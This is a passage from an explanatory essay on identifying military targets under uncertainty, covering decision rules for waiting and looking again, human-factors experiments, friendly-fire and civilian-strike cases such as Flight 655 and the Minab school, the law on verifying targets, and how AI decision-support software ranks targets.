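Treating the harm from waiting as fixed is a simplification, since waiting does more harm if the contact is hostile. Waiting also helps only if the crew can use the time to learn something, for instance by sending another radio warning. Software could apply the rule as easily as a person if its probabilities were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the contacts it scored at 0.80 turned out to be hostile. Real attacks are rare, so militaries have few cases for checking this calibration.

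### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) tested how well people label ships in a simulation. The analysis covered 35 participants, nearly nine in ten of them students. In each 12-minute scenario, they labelled 30 ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Each ship had seven features, such as whether its tracking transponder was on, and the display showed each suspicious feature as a red square. Up to two red squares meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. The features changed twice during each scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

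Participants labelled vessels correctly 81% of the time, not counting four people whom the researchers excluded for unusually low scores. Wrong labels tended to be one step too mild, with suspect vessels labelled uncertain or uncertain ones labelled friendly. Participants recognised 96 to 98% of the friendly vessels but only 60 to 75% of the suspect ones. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 90% of the time. They rarely confused friendly with suspect.

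Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy that avoids overstating threats, but participants may simply have missed some of the cues. "Uncertain" meant a fixed count of cues, regardless of how sure the participant felt. A vessel with four red squares was always "uncertain", and anyone who counted correctly would have scored 100%. Overlooking a red square lowers the count, and people probably overlook squares more often than they imagine extra ones. Participants did only slightly better in training (83%), when they had the rules in front of them, which suggests that they had more trouble keeping up with the display than remembering the rules.

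American soldiers erred in the other direction in a friend-or-foe test that Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) describe in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*. Seventy-nine soldiers, all men, stood in a virtual-reality room with a rifle while figures in camouflage walked towards them. They had learned which pattern the enemy wore, and had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. To create doubt, the researchers blended the two sides' patterns on some figures. They compared decisions about pure patterns with decisions about blends that were 65% one side's and 35% the other's.

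The soldiers shot about 12% of the friendly figures when the patterns were clear and about 28% when they were blended. They received an electric shock for errors in one session and a harmless vibration in the other, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between the two sessions.

The soldiers did shift towards shooting when the markings were ambiguous, but they started out cautious. Averaged over both sessions, they let about 27% of clearly marked enemies pass, more than double the rate at which they shot clearly marked friends. With blended patterns, they missed about 21% of enemies and shot about 28% of friends, so the two errors were nearly balanced. This shift is better described as a loss of restraint than as the soldiers becoming trigger-happy. Each session included only 15 of these decisions, spread over several levels of clarity, so each soldier's error rates are based on very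 few cases.

The most obvious difference between the experiments is that students who were unsure about a vessel could label it "unknown", while soldiers who were unsure about a figure had to shoot or let it pass. Under the decision rule, a contact that would otherwise merit waiting may become a target when waiting is impossible.

The consequences also differed, since the students' labels led to nothing, whereas the soldiers faced an approaching figure that might be an enemy. Cantelon and colleagues mention earlier research in which participants said they shot everyone to reduce their chance of being "shot" themselves. In terms of the rule, those participants treated missing an enemy as a serious error. Finally, the soldiers had to see through a blurred pattern, while the students counted clear symbols.

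Any of these differences could explain the results, and neither experiment varied them one at a time. A direct test would be to give the soldiers a third response, such as holding fire and calling out a challenge, and see whether they still shot 28% of the friends. Schulze and colleagues plan to add software that recommends a label, and later to show how confident the software is, but their published results involve no AI help.

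### The USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed the airliner and killed about 290 people.

The crew had reasons to be suspicious. The aircraft had left 27 minutes late, was flying directly towards the ship and didn't answer repeated radio warnings. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to pass the ship's position to an attacker.

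Other cues suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use. It emitted no radar signals that would have identified it as a fighter. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, although F-4s from the same airfield had threatened American vessels in April 1988.

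The ship's recordings show that its sensors collected accurate data, but the crew made two errors. Early on, an operator saw a military transponder code associated with F-14s and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a different aircraft, because the operator had left the receiver set to the range of the airfield instead of moving it along with the airliner. In the last minute or so before the captain fired, the sailor responsible for passing on information about air contacts reported, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing.

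A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person convinced of a story may reject or misperceive data that don't fit it. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he trusted the sailor and passed the report on. The large displays the captain was watching couldn't show altitude as it changed.

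The senior officers who reviewed the Department of Defense inquiry disagreed about whether the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either mistake changed the outcome. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone said "F-14", and Crowe thought the captain would have had to treat it the same way under that label.

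If Crowe was right, the label was a bigger problem than the misreadings. It included the word "unidentified" but required the crew to treat the contact as an enemy, so they had no real "unknown" category. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because he had no matching radar emissions. He decided to fire when the aircraft was about ten miles away, when he thought he would soon be unable to defend the ship.

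Crowe had already given the public an account close to the crew's. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that he had said the plane was diving and outside its corridor, and that the inquiry contradicted him on both points.

### Patriot's friendly targets in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a computer's wrong classification. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew checked for a transponder reply and got none. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen.

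The Ministry of Defence summary lists several failures behind the classification. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so an ordinary descent could match them. The inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't indicate. Its unencrypted transponder might still have identified it, but nobody had loaded the codes for that mode into the battery's equipment. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

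The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American investigators nevertheless found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew could follow the rules and still fire too early because the rules allowed them to rely on a classification that was less reliable than they knew.

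During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, nine of which were real missiles. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully fixed the problem. Crews didn't learn about it in training and had little practice in noticing such errors. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

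The problem was worse because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot shot down only about one in 20,000 of those flights, yet 18% of the targets that American crews fired at were friendly. The board also found that the encrypted transponder system performed very poorly.

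Automatic classification had successes as well as failures. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but thought it unsuitable when many friendly aircraft were flying. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

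That remedy wouldn't have saved Flight 655, where people already made the judgement and the computer had the right altitude. After the disaster, Crowe proposed showing officers whether a contact was ascending or descending, so they could see the machine's data for themselves. The Vincennes crew needed that data to correct their mistake. In the Patriot case the machine was wrong, and the battery needed people with other information to correct it. Putting a person in the loop achieved little in either case, because the person who approved the shot relied on the same wrong report or symbol.

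### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Better equipment hasn't ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones, fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

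The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes repeated failures of the ship's IFF system and of the data link that shares aircraft positions. The sailors on duty didn't know the IFF system wasn't working. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had just started their shift, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

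"Unknown" was a reasonable label for a contact that the ship's equipment couldn't identify. The error was to then treat it as a cruise missile, and the investigators concluded that the captain had other information that should have stopped him. They also blamed poor preparation, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. According to Breaking Defense, they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A crew that thinks its IFF system works will take the lack of a reply from a friendly jet as strong evidence that it is an enemy, even though a broken system gets no reply from any aircraft.

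People can also keep a wrong label despite clear evidence against it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Over the next minutes, word spread that the target might have been friendly, but nobody gave any orders.

More cases followed in the war with Iran. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December. The military is still investigating the loss of the F-16, so nobody outside the military can yet say whether a person or a machine mislabelled it.

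### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to use "civilian" as the default label for a person whose status is in doubt. A related article requires them to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy isn't using normally civilian objects, such as houses and schools, for military action. Attackers may still watch and gather more information, which fits the decision rule's "wait", but they may not attack merely because a contact is still unidentified.

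The presumption is less helpful when a ship's crew is trying to identify a radar contact. The Protocol's protections here mainly concern attacks that affect civilians on land. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement by experts of the law of war at sea, contains a similar presumption for protected ships and aircraft. It applies when a crew knows that a contact is an airliner but suspects that the enemy is misusing it, and the crew of the Vincennes didn't know that their contact was an airliner. A presumption of civilian status also doesn't protect a friendly fighter, because a fighter isn't civilian.

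Crews in this position usually act under rules of self-defence. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes the conflict between the right of self-defence and the duty to distinguish civilians from enemies. It opens with an imaginary American destroyer whose weapons need an operator's permission to fire. Supersonic missiles hit the ship less than five seconds after the alarm. Montgomery argues that AI could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law when time is short, if people can trust it. The scenario shows why a navy might want automatic classification, but trust helps only if the classification is right, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted one that was wrong.

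Governments and lawyers also disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops. France made a similar declaration about protecting troops. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, given the circumstances and the information available, that the target was a combatant.

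The United States never ratified the Protocol. In its 2015 *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained such a presumption. It reversed this in a 2023 revision, telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The word "indicates" doesn't specify how strong the information must be.

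Some argue that only substantial doubt should require soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian, because soldiers are almost never certain. If any doubt were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful, and enemy fighters could gain protection just by dressing as civilians. Those who favour a lower threshold reply that mistakes harm civilians, and that a presumption reserved for substantial doubt adds little to the ordinary duty to verify a target. No treaty defines the threshold as a probability. The "near certainty" standard that American forces had to meet in Somalia until 2017 was government policy, and was stricter than what Washington thought the law required.

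A deeper disagreement is whether danger to the attacker should affect how much evidence an attack requires. Under the British declaration, the required evidence can fall as waiting becomes more dangerous, much as the attack threshold falls in the table. On a stricter reading, the same degree of doubt protects a person however close the threat seems. That is a lot to ask of a crew that may be seconds from being hit. But the British reading gives commanders the most latitude when they have had the least time to check, and aboard the Vincennes a glance at the altitude readout would have contradicted the report that the aircraft was diving.

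## Deciding when there is enough intelligence

Suppose the analysts now think the truck at the edge of the wood is an enemy rocket launcher, but they aren't sure. They can send the drone past again, ask for a satellite image, or find out whether anyone has intercepted radio signals nearby. All of this takes time, and the truck may drive off or fire while they wait. Eventually somebody has to stop collecting information and either recommend an attack or leave the truck alone.

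Statisticians call deciding when to stop gathering information a *stopping problem*. The general rule is to look again as long as the expected benefit of another look outweighs the harm from the delay. A crew that keeps a contact labelled "unknown" is in effect judging that another look is still worth the delay. Software can track the probabilities and calculate the value of another look, but people have to specify how bad a mistake or a delay would be.

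### What another look is worth

Suppose one in five trucks of this kind in this kind of place is a launcher, so the odds that a given truck is a launcher are 1 to 4. A drone pass produces the report "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 20% of other trucks. That report is four times as likely for a launcher as for another truck, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A report of "no launcher" divides them by 4.

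Suppose a commander rates the harm of hitting a farm truck at 1,000 and the harm of letting a launcher go at 100. Attacking then has the lower expected harm only when the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is above 1,000 / 1,100, or about 91%.

| "Launcher" reports so far | Odds | Probability | Value of one more look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 24 |
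| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 28 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 0 |

The last column compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding after one more pass. If the probability that the truck is a launcher is 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80 for leaving it alone and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 for attacking, so the staff would leave it alone. If they look again, there is a 68% chance of another "launcher" report, which would raise the probability to 94%. Attacking would then have the lower expected loss, about 59. There is a 32% chance of the opposite report, which would lower the probability to 50%. Leaving the truck alone would then have the lower expected loss, 50. The average is 0.68 × 59 + 0.32 × 50, or about 56, so looking again reduces the expected loss by 24.

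Another look has value only if it might change the decision. When the probability is already 98.5%, another look has no value, because even a contrary report would leave the probability at 94%, and the staff would still attack. Ordering a fifth pass for reassurance would only delay the attack.

The zeros at the top of the table are for a single look, which can't take the probability from 20% to above 91%. Software that calculated only the value of the next look would therefore never send the drone. But a series of looks can pass 91%. If the staff start at 20% and keep looking until they reach either 98.5% or about 6%, their expected cost from mistakes falls from 20 to about 7, and they need just over two looks on average. The series is worth starting if each look costs no more than about 5.

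If the truck's engine starts and the expected loss from waiting for another pass jumps to 40, staff who have reached 94% should attack, since the next look is worth only 28. Staff who have reached only 80% should also stop looking, but they should let the truck go, because that has a lower expected loss than attacking.

The same reasoning helps decide where to send a drone that can't visit every site before it runs short of fuel. A site at 94% is worth more of the drone's time than one at 98.5%, even though the second is more likely to contain a launcher. If a look at another site is worth half as much as a look at the 94% site, but the flight there takes a third as long, the drone should go there first. Computers are well suited to this planning because the number of possible routes grows very fast with the number of sites. But the computer can only use the values it has, so if an old record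 lists a site as certain, it will assign no value to checking it.

### Three reports from one source

As with the cues about an approaching aircraft, multiplying the odds works only if the looks are independent. If the three "launcher" reports come from three analysts who all read the same old database entry, they count as one report, and the odds are 1 to 1 (a probability of 50%) rather than 16 to 1 (94%).

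Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of farm trucks carry long pipes under netting and look like launchers from every angle to that drone's camera. The drone will misidentify those trucks on every pass. Any number of "launcher" reports can then multiply the odds by at most 1 / 0.05, or 20, which raises them from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83%. That is still below the 91% the staff need. A radio intercept or someone who knows the farm could provide the remaining evidence, because the pipes don't affect either source.

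In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that none of the military or intelligence databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. Checking every database would therefore not have revealed the error.

This mistake is easier to make with software. A system that merges many feeds may show five sources beside a target when four were copied from the fifth years ago. To count sources properly, the system would need to record where each piece of information came from and when someone last observed the target. The date of that observation matters more than the date someone last edited the file.

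### An experiment on when people stop

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide they have seen enough, and how a machine's help changes this. They analysed data from 126 adults recruited online, who were not selected for naval experience.

Each participant steered a ship on a screen among six others. One of the six was hostile, and it either hunted the participant's ship by closing the distance or shadowed it by copying its moves to stay about as far away. The other five followed their own courses. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single move was weak evidence. Participants had to manoeuvre to expose the hostile ship, for example by turning left several times to see which ship kept turning left as well. They made between 5 and 35 moves, stopping when they chose, and then named the hostile ship and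 its behaviour. A random guess would get both right about 8% of the time.

Participants did eight trials alone, then 16 with an automated aid, then two alone again. From the sixth move on, the aid highlighted the ship whose movements best matched hunting or shadowing. Half the participants also saw the reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

With the aid, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, and the average number of moves fell from 20 to 16. The aid highlighted the right ship 87% of the time, so Patton and colleagues conclude that people and machine together did worse than the machine alone. The shortfall is probably smaller than the gap between 75% and 87%, because participants also had to name the ship's behaviour. They named it correctly in 93% of the trials in which they chose the right ship. Someone who always chose the highlighted ship and was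 equally good at naming its behaviour would have scored about 81%.

The aid's accuracy improved with each move and, in simulations, levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves. Participants stopped after 16 on average, which saved time but gave up some of the accuracy they could have had. It is impossible to say whether they stopped too early, because the experiment set no penalty for a wrong answer or a further move. People who made more moves were more accurate, with or without the aid, but they may also have been more careful.

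When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, participants still agreed with it 71% of the time. They agreed with it in 87% of all trials, which implies that they accepted roughly 89% of its correct answers. So they could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. Some of their agreement with wrong answers was surely misplaced trust, but the participant and the aid were also watching the same ships make the same moves. If an innocent ship happened to turn left whenever the participant did, it would fool both. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two observers with separate information.

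That may also be part of why the explanations made little difference. People who saw them trusted the aid slightly more, rating it 5.49 on a seven-point scale against 5.03. They were no more accurate, made about as many moves, and followed the aid's wrong answers about as often (74% against 68%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). They apparently did read the explanation, since they paused longer when it first appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' past moves left people too little capacity to use it, or that they could already recognise the behaviour once they knew which ship to watch. The explanation also only counted moves that had just taken place on the screen, so it gave participants a reason for the advice but not another look at the ships.

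After the aid was removed, accuracy fell below its starting level, even though participants had by then done 24 trials. Patton and colleagues infer that people hadn't used the aided trials to learn the task. A habit of stopping early may have contributed, because participants made only about 17 moves in these last trials. The size of the drop is uncertain because each person did only two of these trials.

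The experiment also made the stopping decision easier than it is at sea. Participants knew that exactly one ship was hostile, so they only had to find the best candidate. A real crew has to consider that there may be no hostile ship among the six, and needs more evidence before naming one. The drop after the aid was removed is probably the most worrying result for a force that depends on such an aid, since an enemy can remove it at any moment by jamming the data link.

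### The duty to verify a target

The law on how long to keep looking comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The rule is part of customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the treaty, including the United States. Britain and many other states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called the obligation "high but not absolute".

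This duty concerns effort rather than certainty. Staff who are 95% sure of a target can still breach the duty if they skipped a two-minute check that might have changed their minds. If they have tried everything practicable and are still only 60% sure, they have met the duty to verify, but the presumption of civilian status may still forbid the attack. The stopping rule makes the same distinction: the value of another look determines whether to continue, and the probability determines what to do afterwards.

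The rule only partly resembles the law. A commander who applies the rule decides how much weight to give each possible harm, and one who placed very little value on a farmer's life would never find looking worthwhile. The law doesn't leave that valuation entirely to the commander. Even after the decision to attack, Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective.

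A person who picks a particular truck for a missile to hit must verify the truck before firing. It is less clear when this duty applies if people choose only a type of target and the weapon finds the individual object. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that this is impossible.

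Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which actual person or object is the target. Before firing a weapon with a launcher profile, an operator can do much of this by studying the area, finding out how often the sensor mistakes other vehicles for launchers, and establishing that enemy launchers of this type are lawful targets. But the duty to verify applies to what the weapon will actually hit, and at launch nobody knows which vehicle that will be. On Sari's account, the duty therefore continues until a person or machine has identified the vehicle.

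The argument is persuasive as a reading of the duty, because a finding about launchers in general doesn't verify this truck. But it leaves a practical gap. The treaty addresses people who plan or decide upon attacks, and once a weapon has flown beyond radio range, no person can do the rest of the verification. One answer is to count the machine's own matching as part of verification, but that conflicts with the Red Cross's further position that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Another is to keep a person connected who can inspect each match. Sari asks, for each element, whether the operator or the system performs it. This is more useful than asking whether a weapon "selects" its targets, since people make part of the selection even with a fully autonomous weapon.

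How much the gap matters depends on where the weapon is used. Sari notes that militaries have so far mainly used automated weapons such as the Phalanx gun against targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. If almost everything that could match the profile is an incoming missile, the operator has done most of the verification by choosing the place. In the earlier example, where only 20 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, a weapon that attacked everything its software flagged would hit the wrong vehicle about 11 times out of 12. Care before launch could not make those matches reliable, so a person or machine would have to check them again after launch.

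Sari points out that an operator can't weigh expected civilian harm against the value of a target without knowing which target it is. If verification is incomplete at launch, this later assessment is incomplete too.

### Whether "reasonable certainty" can be a number

Militaries describe the required degree of certainty in words. The rules of engagement card that American land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". The policy that covered strikes in Somalia until 2017 required "near certainty". Officers can rank these phrases, but the phrases don't specify probabilities, so one officer may take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%.

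A numerical threshold would make the trade-off explicit. If attacking is justified only when the probability of having the right target is above p, then hitting the wrong target must count as p / (1 − p) times as bad as letting the right one go. That ratio is 4 at a threshold of 80%, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. A commander who is content with 80% for a truck on a farm track has implicitly accepted a ratio of 4.

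Officers could also use a number to work out what a standard means over a whole campaign. Nearly 900 strikes were reported for the first 12 hours of the war with Iran. If every target had a true probability of 95% of being the intended kind, about 45 of those strikes would hit something else. At 99%, about 9 would. An officer responsible for all 900 shouldn't feel safe with 95%, even if an officer approving a single target might.

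Lawyers have resisted such figures for good reasons. Militaries rarely learn the truth about enough of their targets to check whether their probabilities are calibrated. A missile destroys much of the evidence, and the people who could say what the building was may be dead or on the other side. Staff who have to enter "95%" before they can proceed may start from that figure and work backwards to justify it. A single threshold would also ignore the difference in stakes between being wrong about an isolated radar in the desert and being wrong about a building in a town. The presumption of civilian status protects people as a matter of right, which fits badly with a formula that accepts weaker evidence when the target is valuable enough.

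None of the legal phrases has a correct numerical translation, but software needs a threshold because it can't compare a score with "reasonable". Commanders and lawyers should set that threshold openly, test it against cases where the answer is known, and treat a score above it as permission to consider the target further. Staff would still need to ask about what the score leaves out, especially how old the information is and whether the sources share an origin.

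### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite pictures show nothing separating the two until a wall went up about a decade ago. A Washington Post analysis, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A target record that treated the building as part of the base was therefore about ten years out of date.

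Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report an internal military investigation's initial finding that American forces were likely responsible. They also report that the officials who put together the targeting packages appeared to have used outdated intelligence. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the coordinates from old data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

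The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, nearly seven years before the attack, but that the note never reached the people preparing the strike because the systems weren't linked. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

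These accounts are compatible, but they describe different failures. The targeting staff apparently never saw the 2019 note, which contained the fact that mattered. The alerts didn't include that fact, but they should have made it clear to the staff that a record was too old to rely on. If CNN's sources are right, a machine correctly prompted people to take another look and they declined. The alert would have been easier to ignore if many other records carried it, because people soon stop noticing a warning that appears on most of the list.

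By the stopping rule, this should have been an easy case. The building couldn't move, and the United States had a say in when the war began, so checking beforehand would have caused very little delay. A check would also probably have changed the decision. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Business Standard, describes two pieces of evidence independent of the old database: a wall painted with bright murals between the school and the base, and the school's years of activity online.

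Checking a long list of targets takes substantial work. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a record with a recent image and search for the site online, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Militaries keep far more targets on file than they strike on the first day, and each check starts to go out of date immediately. But a staff that can't recheck everything can begin with the oldest records and the buildings nearest to civilians, and this target belonged in both groups.

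Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the case differently, telling Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Even if the neighbouring compound was a lawful target, that wouldn't settle whether the school was one. Missiles hit at least six other buildings in the compound, and the attackers had to verify each building they aimed at. In Sari's terms, they may have done three parts of the work adequately for the base and still failed to establish what the school was.

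A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion in September. It found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, as quoted in Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026). According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime, and its investigators called the American conduct reckless. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. It also lacked the American account, because the US government didn't answer its requests for information and meetings.

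A force can breach the duty to verify without intending to hit a school, so the United States' statement that it never intentionally targets civilians doesn't answer the finding. President Trump has given conflicting accounts, saying in June that "mistakes are made" and also that he didn't think the missile was American. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to a report The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July.

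The Pentagon's own account should be the fullest. Egypt Independent reports that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By then it had published no account of who vetted and validated the target, what they looked at, or how long they had. "Several layers" of review could mean several independent checks that all failed or several people reading one record, and each would need a different remedy.

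The part AI played is also unresolved. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the campaign's top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder adds that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was embedded in that system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that software proposed the school as a target, ranked it or chose the weapon that hit it. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people.

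That conclusion may be right about where the error began, since the record was wrong long before anyone used a language model for targeting, but AI could still have contributed to the strike. Software that turns old records into a ranked list within minutes can pass an error along faster than people used to, and may leave staff with more targets to check in the same time. It could also have prevented the strike if it had connected the 2019 note to the target file. To tell what part the software played, investigators would need its logs for this target, including what it displayed and what the staff did next.

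The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether this helps will depend on which sources the software checks. It could provide an independent check by comparing targets with recent satellite images and local websites, including thousands of sites that analysts have no time to revisit. But if it had only compared the school's target file with the database the file came from, it would have repeated the database's error of listing the school as a naval facility.

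## Drawing up target lists and planning attacks

Suppose the extra looks have satisfied the staff that the truck at the edge of the wood is an enemy rocket launcher. It is still one of thousands of targets for a limited number of aircraft, guns and rockets. Somebody has to put it on a list, decide how urgent it is, choose a weapon and fit the attack into a plan with all the others. American staffs used to do this by moving detections by hand between separate systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who put the number at "about eight or nine systems" in a March 2026 talk. Newer decision-support systems do the whole job on one screen, and at each step they apply a choice that a person made earlier.

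### How software turns records into a ranked list

The software starts by merging records. A radar track, an intercepted radio signal and a drone picture may all come from one truck, or from three different vehicles. The program treats them as one object if they are close enough in place and time, and someone has to set the limits. If the distance limit is 500 metres, the program may attach a rocket unit's radio signal to a farm truck parked nearby, so that two sources seem to implicate the truck. One launcher may appear on the list three times if the limit is 20 metres.

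The software then compares the merged records with a definition of a target and nominates whatever matches well enough. For vehicles, the definition may be a list of equipment types. For people, it has to specify what makes someone a member of an armed group, such as carrying a weapon, drawing a salary or regularly phoning a known commander. Somebody also chooses the minimum score for adding a person or building to the target list.

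A target's rank depends on the aim of the operation. Suppose a program multiplies three numbers for each target: its value to the campaign, the probability that its file identifies it correctly, and the probability that it will still be there when the weapon arrives. The table shows three targets under two aims.

| Target | Correctly identified | Still there | Value and score if the aim is to disrupt command | Value and score if the aim is to stop rocket fire |
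|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | 0.60 | 0.90 | 100, scores 54 | 40, scores 22 |
| Ammunition store | 0.98 | 1.00 | 40, scores 39 | 60, scores 59 |
| The truck | 0.94 | 0.50 | 50, scores 24 | 100, scores 47 |

When the commander changes the goal, the command post drops from first to last and the truck rises to second, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

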